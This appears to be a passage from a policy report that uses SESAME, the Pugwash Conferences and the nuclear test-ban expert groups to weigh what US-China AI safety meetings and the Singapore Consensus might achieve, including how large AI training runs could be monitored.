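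The claim about attitudes rests mostly on testimony. Areej Abuhammad, a protein researcher at the University of Jordan, said in Symmetry's *Shining with possibility* that she hoped scientists from the region would "learn to trust and respect each other", though she did not expect this to solve the region's problems quickly. DW's *SESAME Field Trip* reported that some Palestinians felt they could not work with Israelis in the political situation of the time. Neither report measured whether anyone's views had changed. People who apply to use a laboratory shared by Israel and Iran are also probably more open to cooperation than their colleagues, so even a survey that found them friendly would be weak evidence that SESAME had changed their views.

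SESAME's reviewers reject 40–50% of proposals, which allows a better test of whether visits change attitudes. Researchers could survey applicants before the decision and again a year or two later, then compare those who narrowly won beam time with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups should be similar in most respects, so a difference in how their attitudes changed would probably be due to the visit.

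There is hardly any evidence that SESAME has changed government policy, and the order of events counts against the claim. Jordan and Israel signed their peace treaty in 1994, a year before the Dahab meeting, so improved relations made the laboratory possible rather than resulting from it. CERN's exchanges with the Soviet Union likewise seem to have followed détente. Relations between Israel and Iran went from assassinations to war while both were members of SESAME.

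That war doesn't prove that SESAME had no effect, because relations might have been even worse without it. A convincing study would compare pairs of states that began scientific cooperation with similar pairs that did not, over many years. It would also have to account for governments choosing their scientific partners partly because relations are already improving. A single laboratory with eight members can't provide that comparison. Even Lausi and colleagues, who include the president of SESAME's Council, write that it has brought excellent science to the region but that its second objective, getting hostile countries to work together for peace, "remains elusive".

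### Survival as the aim

Many defenders of scientific cooperation would reply that maintaining contact is itself the aim. Ali, Barone and colleagues (2024) made this case in *A Science4Peace initiative* after CERN decided to end its cooperation with Russia. They argue that scientific contact matters most in a crisis, and that countries will stop investing in shared projects if they risk being expelled. They rely on principle and CERN's history and don't measure political effects, but their argument explains why someone could value SESAME without expecting it to end a war. Vincent McBrierty, a physicist involved in the project's early stages, told The Irish Times that he couldn't think of any other situation that would bring such a disparate group of countries together.

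There are also good reasons to keep SESAME open that don't depend on peace. It gives scientists a world-class machine close to home and aims to slow the emigration of researchers from the region.

The reply is weaker as a defense of SESAME's diplomatic value. A surviving channel helps diplomats only if they use it, and this one is for discussing budgets and beamlines. Governments have other ways to pass messages to an enemy. For example, Jordan's intelligence service keeps in touch with the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, according to Intelligence Online.

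### What carries over to AI

The United States and China compete over AI in a way that SESAME's members don't compete over synchrotron light. Iran loses nothing when an Israeli team studies a protein, but if American and Chinese scientists compare methods for finding dangerous capabilities in a model, each side may learn how advanced the other is or pick up a technique that improves its own systems. Both governments therefore have more reason than SESAME's members ever had to restrict what their scientists say at AI meetings, or to keep them from attending.

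Unlike SESAME, an AI meeting also doesn't let rivals work side by side without cooperating. A scientist who avoids every colleague from a hostile country can still go home from Jordan with useful data. A meeting in Singapore offers mostly conversation, so participants who won't talk to each other have little reason to come.

Some of SESAME's rules should still help keep rivals attending AI meetings. A host could guarantee visas before choosing a venue, excuse absences that sanctions or fighting make unavoidable, and refuse to exclude anyone over a dispute unrelated to the meeting. But SESAME's record suggests that a host could have perfect attendance for twenty years without making conflict any less likely, so attendance is a poor measure of whether a meeting reduces catastrophic risk.

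AI meetings have better prospects than SESAME in one respect. SESAME's Council could meet for decades without addressing Iran's nuclear program, one of the main issues in the war. But tests for dangerous capabilities bear directly on what Washington and Beijing would have to negotiate. Officials could use them even if the scientists' meetings had not improved relations.

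## How did Pugwash move from scientific exchange to arms control?

The founders of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs wanted to talk about nuclear weapons. Unlike CERN and SESAME, Pugwash had no particle accelerator to run. From 1957 the conferences brought together senior scientists from both sides of the Cold War, who attended as private individuals and told their governments what they had learned. In 1995 the organization shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had been its first secretary general.

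The Pugwash scientists discussed arms control at their first meeting, rather than waiting until exchanges on neutral science had built trust between them. Over the next few years, they moved from assessing the danger to drafting measures that negotiators could use.

### From hazards to proposals

Some of the founders had been giving governments political advice since the Second World War. Physics Today's *The early days of Pugwash* goes back to the Chicago branch of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In June 1945 a committee there sent the US Secretary of War a report that opposed using the bomb against civilians and called for international control of nuclear energy. Its main author, Eugene Rabinowitch, later organized the American side of Pugwash.

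The hydrogen bomb gave scientists a new reason to organize. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a statement in London that he had signed with Albert Einstein and nine others. The statement, *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Pugwash, 1955), asked scientists to "assemble in conference to appraise the perils" of weapons of mass destruction and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully.

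Two years later, 22 scientists met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, at a conference paid for by the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. They included seven Americans, three Soviet scientists and one from China, according to McMaster University's *The First Pugwash Conference*. They divided their work into three topics: the hazards of atomic energy, the control of nuclear weapons, and the social responsibility of scientists. In their closing statement, published in Thinkers Lodge's *Statement of International Meeting*, they said their political differences made it hard to agree on controversial matters, but they called for an end to the arms race and a suspension of bomb tests. According to British Pugwash (2025), the organization still works on all three topics.

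The proposals became more specific as governments began to negotiate. The second conference, in 1958, discussed how to inspect compliance with a nuclear test ban, and one in 1959 tried to revive the official talks in Geneva. In 1961 working groups became a regular part of the program.

By September 1963, when 64 participants met in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, Pugwash was drafting proposals much like those of a foreign ministry. The proceedings, Pugwash (1963), include a plan for confidence-building measures to reduce fear of a surprise attack in Central Europe. Control posts at major transport centers would watch for troops massing, and officers from each side would live with the other side's forces and have their own means of contacting their governments. The same working group also proposed a permanent international organization to verify disarmament through inspections.

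### What the working rules did

The organizers combined this political agenda with rules meant to make the meetings safe to attend. *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*, a collection of archival studies edited by Kraft and Sachse (2020), describes how the rules worked.

Participants came as individuals, "representing nobody but ourselves", as Rotblat put it. This let scientists explore compromises without committing their governments, which could disown the results. Kraft and Sachse call it a myth that scientists could set aside national loyalties, because participants often argued along bloc lines. But they think the myth helped by giving people a reason to come and to return after a bad meeting.

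Pugwash sessions were private, and participants were not to attribute remarks outside the room. The leadership chose whom to invite, circulated papers in advance, and set aside small rooms for unplanned conversations. In working groups, a few people who knew a narrow problem well could concentrate on it. In Dubrovnik five groups worked on separate questions, so a dispute over Central Europe did not have to hold up the discussion of seismology.

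The organizers also avoided making every participant agree on a public text. After Dubrovnik, the leadership issued the press statement, which presented most proposals as suggestions from particular working groups. The fuller proceedings went to heads of state and past participants, who were not supposed to publish them. Some scientists also reported in person. After the 1958 conference, Jerome Wiesner, an American electronics researcher, told President Eisenhower and his science advisers that a test ban would not endanger US security.

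Governments sometimes kept scientists from attending Pugwash conferences. China's government stopped sending scientists after 1960 and did not resume until 1985. In 1962, NATO travel restrictions kept East German scientists away from a conference in London. East and West German participants wrote to each other instead, and their correspondence contributed to a Pugwash study group on European security.

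The subject also put some scientists off. When Rotblat asked British scientists why they had ignored an earlier questionnaire about Pugwash, 17.5% said they did not want to be involved in anything political. Overall, 48% favored the conferences, 27% opposed them and 25% were indifferent. A host that broadens an AI meeting's agenda might lose some scientists as well as some governments.

Pugwash's sponsor, Eaton, publicly promoted friendship with the Soviet Union, and in 1960 Soviet officials awarded him the Lenin Peace Prize. The American organizers eventually refused his money because his politics threatened their claim to neutrality.

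### The sealed seismic stations

The best-known technical proposal from Pugwash concerned underground nuclear tests. By 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a test ban for several years. An underground explosion can be mistaken for an earthquake because both shake the ground in much the same way, a problem official experts had studied since 1958. Western governments wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government objected to having many foreign inspectors on its territory.

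American negotiators had already suggested adding unmanned stations to a network of staffed posts. At the London conference in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists outlined a large system of automatic stations, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Sealed instruments, soon called "black boxes", would record tremors and be sent periodically to an international authority for checks and analysis. The seal would make it harder for the host country to tamper with the records, and no foreign staff would need to live at the station.

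The proposal reached governments quickly. In November the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Parliament that it had limitations but that anything narrowing the gap with Moscow deserved careful study. He thought the boxes might reduce the number of unidentified tremors without removing the need for verification (Hansard, 1962).

By December the Soviet Union had offered to place three black boxes on its territory and give international staff access to them. Three stations fell well short of the large system the scientists had outlined. A British minister, Joseph Godber, replied that well-placed stations could help detect tremors and, to some extent, identify them, but that some events would still require a visit (Hansard, 1962).

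The two sides then argued over the number of inspections. Moscow agreed to three a year, an offer it had made before. Washington started at ten to twelve and came down to seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. In Hansard's *Nuclear Tests*, one British member of Parliament suggested that Moscow accept nine or ten automatic stations in exchange for the West accepting fewer inspections. But the United States still regarded the stations as a supplement to inspections and national detection systems, as the Federation of American Scientists explained, and the two sides did not agree on a number.

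In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal, so the boxes were not needed to enforce it. A month later, a working group in Dubrovnik returned to the problem of detecting underground tests. It proposed that the three governments exchange records of earthquakes and explosions and that specialists from several countries run an international seismic station.

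The black boxes show what scientists could and couldn't do for a live negotiation. The basic idea already existed, but American and Soviet scientists had endorsed the same version of it, and within about three months Moscow had offered a much smaller one. Better instruments could reduce the number of ambiguous tremors, but Washington still had to decide how much risk of cheating to accept, and Moscow how many foreign inspectors to admit. If AI researchers develop a good test for a dangerous capability, their governments will still face similar choices.

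### The argument over missile defense

In the dispute over missile defense, the scientists needed more than a new instrument, because they had to argue against something that sounded harmless. A missile defense system uses interceptors to destroy incoming warheads. But if one side can stop some of its rival's missiles, the rival may build more to ensure enough get through. In a crisis, each side might also fear that the other would strike first and rely on its interceptors to stop the weakened retaliation. A defensive system could therefore speed up the arms race and make war more likely.

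The biologist Matthew Meselson submitted a paper to the Dubrovnik conference on how missile defense might affect international relations. Early in 1964, at the next conference, in India, the engineer Jack Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann argued that such defenses would fuel the arms race. The Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a smaller body with roots in Pugwash, gave scientists from the two countries another place to discuss missile defense, where they no longer had to divide their time with the Balkans or the role of non-aligned states.

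Soviet leaders were slow to change their policy. In June 1967 Prime Minister Aleksei Kosygin rejected the American case for limits on missile defenses when he met President Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey. Official arms talks began in 1969, and in 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each side two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors each.

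Scientists had therefore put the argument to Soviet colleagues years before Moscow accepted limits. They also had an unusual link to Kosygin, whose daughter, the political scientist Liudmila Gvishiani, attended several Pugwash meetings in the late 1960s and early 1970s. According to Kraft and Sachse, the political scientist Bernd Kubbig, who studied the treaty's origins, called the Pugwash scientists "icebreakers", which seems fair because they made a difficult subject easier to discuss.

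It is harder to show that Pugwash changed the outcome. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to sign, since interceptors were expensive and unreliable and a treaty would also limit the American system. In a Moscow archive, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista found a 1972 document in which Soviet participants assessed Pugwash's effect on the negotiations. The document is useful evidence of what they believed, but they were reporting to the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and had an interest in making their work look worthwhile.

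### How much influence did the scientists have?

Pugwash has made fairly strong claims about its influence. British Pugwash's *Pugwash history* credits it with contributing to the 1963 test ban and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1962 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the superpowers keep a minimum nuclear deterrent while they disarmed. Pugwash (1964) said there was "little doubt" that the conferences had inspired this proposal, and noted how closely their ideas matched those in official talks. But the ideas could also have passed from governments to the conferences, since participants followed the official talks closely and Soviet delegates may have tried out their government's ideas on foreign colleagues.

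Academic work gives more careful reasons to take Pugwash seriously. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) examines nuclear testing, missile defense and conventional forces in Europe, and argues that transnational contacts gave scientists openings to influence Soviet leaders. In 1992, Emanuel Adler described Pugwash as a "switchboard" through which people made and kept connections. He drew on the concept of an epistemic community, a network of experts who agree on how a problem works and whom policymakers recognize as authorities. When officials are unsure what to do, such a network can supply a shared diagnosis and a remedy.

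Evangelista rejects that label for Pugwash, though he thinks its work mattered. In his commentary in Kraft and Sachse's collection, he points out that experts disagreed on many technical questions. On radioactive fallout, Linus Pauling and Andrei Sakharov warned of genetic damage to future generations, while government scientists in both countries thought the doses were too small to matter. Evangelista thinks public outcry, rather than scientific consensus, made governments act. He also doubts that many leaders regarded Pugwash as an authority.

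The six scientists behind the black boxes needed only a proposal that officials on both sides were willing to discuss, which is easier to get than agreement among all physicists. AI scientists disagree about risk too, so a theory that depends on consensus would give them little hope of influence.

State supervision is a stronger reason to doubt that the scientists reasoned together independently. Communist governments chose delegates they considered politically reliable, briefed them before conferences and questioned them afterward. Fabian Lüscher, a historian of Soviet science, writes in the same collection that these delegates had to persuade Western colleagues that they thought for themselves while repeating enough of the official line to keep the Communist Party's support.

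Supervision also made Soviet delegates useful, because they had better access to their government than many Western participants had to theirs. Yet they had less freedom to criticize it, a combination Evangelista calls the "paradox of state strength". Nikita Khrushchev took an interest himself and, after hearing from the physicist Leo Szilard, overruled his Foreign Ministry, which had preferred to work with organizations more openly friendly to communism.

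The pressure on American participants was less formal. McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, refused to arrange the customary presidential greeting for the 1964 conference. The physicist Bernard Feld, a leader of the American group, later admitted that he had taken a more "establishment" line than usual in 1965 because he felt Washington was testing the group.

Congress had been openly hostile before that. In 1961 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, under Thomas Dodd, published a staff analysis that portrayed the conferences as a tool of Soviet propaganda and the American participants as dupes. The historian Paul Rubinson, also in Kraft and Sachse's collection, finds that the analysis had no immediate effect on the American group. But conservative senators revived the accusations in the 1963 test-ban hearings, where they claimed that Soviet scientists had lied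 to Wiesner in Moscow three years earlier. The treaty's opponents still lacked the votes to stop it, and it went into effect.

Even when policy moved in the same direction as Pugwash, it had other causes. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both governments into looking for agreements, and the journalist Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in the months before the test ban. Declassified records at the National Security Archive show that world opinion, pressure from allies and worries about the spread of nuclear weapons shaped the American position.

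Historians may never separate these causes, because Pugwash leaders did much of their business by telephone or in person, partly to protect confidences, and governments have kept many nuclear records secret. Kraft and Sachse therefore suggest studying more than narrow influence on policy, and they cite Pugwash's long life as one sign that it was useful. SESAME's record is a reason to be cautious about that measure. The black-box proposal is stronger evidence, since British ministers discussed it by name and Moscow offered a version of it.

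### A technical alternative from the same years

Another Cold War institution did choose a technical agenda. American and Soviet negotiators spent years planning the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, which opened in Austria in 1972. Its researchers used computer models to study problems common to industrial societies, such as managing the environment. Bundy, who had been so cold toward Pugwash, was one of the institute's main American sponsors. Eglė Rindzevičiūtė, who wrote a history of the institute, found that its founders took particular care to avoid any association with disarmament activists.

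Despite this, modelers in networks connected to the institute later worked on nuclear winter, the severe cooling that could follow a nuclear war. Rindzevičiūtė argues that their work made global computer modeling respectable in the Soviet Union and encouraged non-Marxist ways of thinking about government. This supports the case for technical meetings, because researchers who had avoided weapons ended up studying what weapons could do. But this shift took years, and the effect she describes was on Soviet thinking rather than on any arms treaty. People who expect dangerous AI systems soon would have trouble relying on such a slow, unplanned process.

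### Do AI scientists have the same openings?

Pugwash had its greatest effect in Washington when someone who knew the conferences also advised the president. In 1960 Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, told Rabinowitch that he was "not at all sure" of their value. Pugwash gained influence the next year, though its scientists' ideas had not become much better, because Wiesner held the same job under Kennedy. He had attended the Moscow conference and told the State Department that the Soviets were willing to work toward a test ban. He later wrote that his Soviet contacts had been very important to his efforts.

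The other condition was a negotiation stuck on a problem that scientists could help with. The black boxes addressed the issue holding up the test-ban talks. The two military proposals for Central Europe in 1963 were at least as detailed, but there was no comparable negotiation in which to use them.

AI scientists now have something like that second condition, because Washington and Beijing have yet to settle which incidents their planned AI channel will cover. A few American and Chinese researchers could draft a definition, test it on past incidents and work out how much a government could disclose without revealing how its best models work. Their work would be more like the black boxes than the red lines scientists have already proposed are, because officials could use it in talks they have already agreed to hold.

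Access to officials is less certain. The Singapore meetings include staff of government safety institutes, who can pass on ideas, but working for an institute isn't the same as advising a president. Evangelista's paradox may apply here too, since Chinese scientists close to the state may find it easier to reach officials but harder to depart from the official position. American researchers can criticize their government freely, but they need officials willing to listen. Many also work for companies that would have to report the incidents, so officials would have reason to ask whose interests a proposed threshold serves. Pugwash participants faced suspicion over their politics, but few worked for a firm with a product to protect.

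## How did technical experts prepare the nuclear test bans?

The Pugwash scientists who proposed sealed seismic stations in 1962 were private individuals. Governments also appointed experts to work out how to check a nuclear test ban, first at a conference in 1958 and later in a standing group that met from 1976 to 1996. Their assignment was technical, but it was meant to prepare for a possible treaty. AI meetings could copy this arrangement, with scientists working out what an agreement would need and diplomats doing the bargaining. The test-ban experts eventually designed a monitoring system that works, but their estimates were also used as arguments in a political dispute, and the treaty they worked toward is still not in force.

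### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

A nuclear test in the air or the sea releases radioactive debris and pressure waves that instruments can detect. A test deep underground can trap its debris, leaving only an earthquake-like tremor to detect, which Pugwash's black boxes would have recorded.

In 1958 the experts relied mainly on the direction of the first ground movement to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should move the ground up at every distant station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. One station isn't enough to tell them apart, and American experts wanted clear readings from five. Background noise often hides the first movement.

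Explosions are harder to detect and to tell apart from earthquakes when their yield (the explosive force, measured in kilotons of TNT) is smaller, because the signal is weaker and small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. Distance matters too, but a closer station isn't always better, because the Earth's structure bends seismic waves away from a "shadow zone" roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometers from the source. A denser network is more likely to have enough stations in the right places. The number of stations needed therefore depended on the smallest explosion that governments wanted to catch, and they couldn't work out from seismology how small that should be.

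The experts also had very little data. Before the conference, only one nuclear explosion had been fully contained underground, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in 1957. About ten earthquakes a day produce seismic waves of similar size, according to Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*.

### The 1958 Conference of Experts

President Eisenhower proposed the technical talks in April 1958. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first objected that ending tests was a political matter, then accepted in May. Eisenhower had called such studies "necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible. Moscow sent a senior diplomat along with its scientists, and the State Department sent three fairly junior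 observers.

Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21. According to Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account the CIA later released, they spent the first two days arguing over the agenda. The Soviet delegation wanted a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. The Western delegation insisted on a purely technical meeting and got its way.

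Politics had already affected who attended. The US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said the American scientists would need no political guidance. But Barth points out in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the delegation consisted of an opponent of a test ban, a moderate supporter and a chairman whom both camps could regard as neutral.

The main dispute was over how many control posts the network needed. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of tremors equivalent to one kiloton or more. The head of the British delegation, William Penney, suggested raising the threshold to five kilotons, which would require only 160 to 170 posts on land, plus about ten ships. Both sides accepted his figures. The Soviet Union would have had 15 to 20 of the posts, each with a staff of at least 30.

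Even this network would have left an estimated 20 to 100 tremors a year equivalent to five kilotons or more unexplained. Inspectors would have had to search 40 to 80 square miles at each site, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* The experts agreed that inspections were necessary but not on who could order one. The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, whereas the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

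Scoville thought the Soviets had made real concessions by accepting the posts, the principle of inspection, and occasional sampling flights with foreign observers on board. He also described how evidence changed their position on how far away instruments could pick up the sound of an explosion. The Soviets had presented theoretical figures. Overnight, three Western scientists analyzed more than 200 observations of real tests and found much shorter ranges, which the Soviets accepted with minor changes.

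### How new data reopened the findings

In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, called Hardtack II. Their signals suggested that an explosion of a given yield resembled a smaller, more common earthquake than the experts had assumed. In January 1959 American negotiators told the Soviets that the Geneva network would meet its 90% standard only at about 20 kilotons, rather than five. The US government had reasonable grounds for reopening the matter. According to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had chaired the Western delegation, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data.

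American scientists looked for ways to restore the lower threshold. The US State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* records their suggestions, including using 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten. They also proposed unmanned stations 170 kilometers apart in earthquake regions, or about 35 for each staffed post. These changes might have solved much of the technical problem, but they would have required putting far more foreign equipment in the Soviet Union.

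Physicists at RAND, an American research organization, also proposed a new theory of how a country could cheat. They calculated that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion, reducing its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so that in principle a 300-kiloton test could look like a one-kiloton test. An American panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Building such a cavity also proved difficult. In 1962 the United States planned one for a test of just 0.1 kilotons, at a cost of $3.2 million, and by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction.

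The experts met again in November and December 1959 and couldn't agree on what the Hardtack data showed. Barth describes how they fitted two different formulas to the same explosions, where *M* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

At 20 kilotons the formulas nearly agree, giving magnitudes of 4.95 and 5.07. At one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2, and because small earthquakes are so common, this gap greatly changes the estimate of how many are as strong as a test. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a one-kiloton test, while the Soviets' final figure was 3,000. The Soviets had left out the smaller explosions and all readings from the shadow zone, which they considered unreliable, while the Americans insisted on using all the data.

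Every scientist's position on these questions matched his nationality. Yet Barth found no evidence that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told its scientists to disagree. The physicist Hans Bethe, one of the Americans who presented the cavity theory, supported a test ban. Honest experts can apparently split along national lines when data are limited and their governments have already committed themselves. The Soviets could concede on sound waves in 1958 because the overall agreement was still achievable, but accepting the American data in 1959 would have undermined that agreement.

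### From earthquakes to inspections

The number of unexplained tremors mattered because each one might justify sending inspectors. Richards and Zavales record the changing positions on inspections in the Soviet Union:

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | A visit for every suspicious unidentified event | Case-by-case decisions, with a veto |
| Early 1960 | 30% of unidentified events, or about 20 visits a year | No quota |
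| March 1961 | 20 a year | 3 a year |
| August 1962 | Fewer than the 12 to 20 proposed earlier | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10 a year | 2 to 3 a year |

Research helped reduce the number of inspections the United States sought. Better records showed that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, rather than 100, and that only 10 to 15 of them would remain unidentified. Moscow regarded inspectors as potential spies and said the number of visits was a political question. Its figure did not depend on earthquake counts, so better seismology could not close the gap between the two sides.

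Some of the pessimistic estimates turned out to be badly wrong. In 1959 a US Air Force seismologist, Carl Romney, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Seismologists had learned to tell earthquakes from explosions by comparing waves that travel through the Earth with waves that travel along its surface, which explosions produce only weakly. The 1959 panel had recommended studying surface waves, but American researchers didn't publish strong evidence for the method until 1963, too late to help the negotiators.

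Richards and Zavales believe that the perceived weakness of seismology did much to prevent a comprehensive ban. That is plausible, but American generals also wanted to keep testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff demanded an extensive program of underground tests before they would support even the 1963 treaty, which didn't cover such tests. Better seismic estimates would have removed an argument against a full ban, but the Joint Chiefs would still have demanded tests.

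### The Group of Scientific Experts

The later experts had much more time and a narrower task. After a meeting in 1973, the Swedish researchers Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman decided that occasional meetings would lead to nothing concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments, as one of its Italian members recalled in a lecture (Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*). On July 22, 1976, the Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, a way of sending their data, and centers to process it.

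The group left treaty questions to others. Its third report (Conference on Disarmament, 1984) described a system to "assist States in their national verification" of a test ban. The system's centers would supply data, and each government would decide whether a tremor was a violation. Diplomats would write the rules for using the system into any future treaty. The group therefore didn't have to settle how many inspections to allow, which the earlier negotiators had failed to agree on. By 1984 it included experts from 30 states, with China as an observer, and it adopted the report unanimously.

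It then tested the design in three worldwide trials:

- In 1984 stations mainly exchanged brief measurements, such as the time and strength of a signal, over the telecommunications network of the world's weather services.
- In 1991 they also exchanged detailed recordings of the waves, over faster links. Up to four experimental data centers, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analyzed data from the first two trials.
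- The third trial began in January 1995, with a single prototype center in Arlington. More than 50 countries took part, and the center ran until February 2000.

The trials mostly used natural earthquakes, so a country could show that its stations and data links worked without revealing anything about its weapons.

Negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in January 1994. Governments instructed the negotiators to take the group's work into account, according to the mandate published by the Acronym Institute. The group had planned 58 primary and 93 auxiliary seismic stations for its third trial, and the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. The prototype center's software went to the treaty's data center in Vienna, and many of the group's members later worked for the new organization or represented their countries there.

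The group made sure that governments had a tested design to work from when they were finally ready. It can't take credit for their decision to negotiate, because by 1994 the Cold War was over and the United States had stopped full-scale testing.

### Measurements at the test sites

The Group of Scientific Experts moved at the pace its governments allowed, but in 1986 an American environmental organization, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), bypassed those governments. On May 28 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site, to demonstrate that verification was "not an obstacle" to a test ban (NRDC, *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report*, 1986). American university scientists set up the first station near the Soviet site in Kazakhstan six weeks later, on July 9 (Berger, Brune and colleagues,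 *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*).

The Soviet Union had paused nuclear testing at the time. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Moscow had not decided whether the Americans could keep recording once tests resumed. In September 1987, American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions to check how well the stations worked. In *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that private organizations can achieve what politicians cannot. That is only partly fair here, since the Soviet partner was a state academy and no foreigner could have worked near the test site without official permission. But the project showed that Moscow would accept American instruments near the test site.

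The two governments ran their own version in 1988, the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear explosion in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. They did this to compare ways of checking a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons but had never entered into force. The governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. This is one of the clearest cases of a joint technical exercise helping to bring an agreement into force, though the leaders had already decided they wanted one.

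### A monitoring system without a treaty in force

The comprehensive treaty, by contrast, has not entered into force, because nine of the 44 named states that must ratify it have not done so. In September 2026, The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel had signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea had done neither. Russia, the ninth, revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga, which isn't one of the 44, ratified in August 2026, bringing the number of parties to 179.

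The US Senate refused to consent to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, according to the Arms Control Association. By then, monitoring was far better than American officials had asked for in 1963. In a declaration published by Japan's Foreign Ministry, supporters of the treaty regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the states whose ratification it still needed to take effect.

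The monitoring network operates anyway and gives governments data they would otherwise lack. But on-site inspections, the subject of so much argument after 1958, can't begin until the treaty enters into force. The network also hasn't ended suspicion among the major powers. President Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny.

### What AI experts could prepare

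A large training run, the long computation that produces an advanced AI model, raises some of the same questions as an underground test. Could outsiders detect one, for instance from a data center's electricity use? Could they distinguish it from ordinary work, such as answering customers' requests? How large must a run be before it matters, and could a developer hide one by splitting it among several sites? Scientists can estimate error rates for each, but governments must again decide how many false alarms to tolerate.

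AI experts would start at a serious disadvantage because AI is harder to monitor than underground explosions, which shake the ground in other countries whether or not the tester cooperates. A satellite can photograph a data center but can't see what its chips are computing, so AI monitoring would probably need the host country's help from the start. Choosing a threshold is also harder. In 1960 both superpowers were willing to limit underground tests to a seismic magnitude of 4.75. Americans thought this corresponded to about 20 kilotons, but it turned out to be about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 at the main Soviet site, where the rock carried signals better. Negotiators could similarly misjudge a limit on the computing power used in training, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing.

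The biggest difference with AI is how fast it changes. The Group of Scientific Experts worked for 20 years, and a nuclear explosion was the same physical event throughout. An AI group that started when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and took as long would finish in 2042, when its first tests would probably be useless. AI experts would need to run small trials within months and revise their methods as the systems change.

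Some of the test-ban delay was avoidable. The first American station in Kazakhstan took six weeks to set up once the Soviet side had agreed, so waiting for permission can take far longer than the technical work. The group was also slow partly because it sent data by telex in the 1970s. Neither the United States nor China has given the Singapore meetings a mandate to prepare an agreement, but a working group could still begin with something harmless, much as the seismologists practiced on earthquakes. Developers in both countries could openly train small models, declaring the times of only some runs, while researchers used agreed measurements to try to tell when training was under way. The experts should settle which instruments to trust and which readings to discard before they see any results, because in 1959 the test-ban experts had to argue about both after their governments already knew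 which answer they wanted.

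## What does the Singapore Consensus cover and leave out?

The scientists who meet in Singapore have no mandate to prepare an agreement, and have concentrated on listing research problems they believe deserve more money and attention. Their list, the Singapore Consensus, came out in 2025, and a new edition followed in 2026. Both editions leave out policy research, but the 2026 edition does deal with several governance questions.

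### Who wrote it and what they agreed on

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a consultation draft, which the eight scientists who planned the meeting prepared before it took place. They drew on the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed survey of the evidence, and on research agendas from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI safety institute and others. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the meeting in Singapore on April 26, 2025, and all of them received the draft for comment. The writers then revised it several times in response to written feedback and in-person discussion. Two of the five writing coordinators worked for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency.

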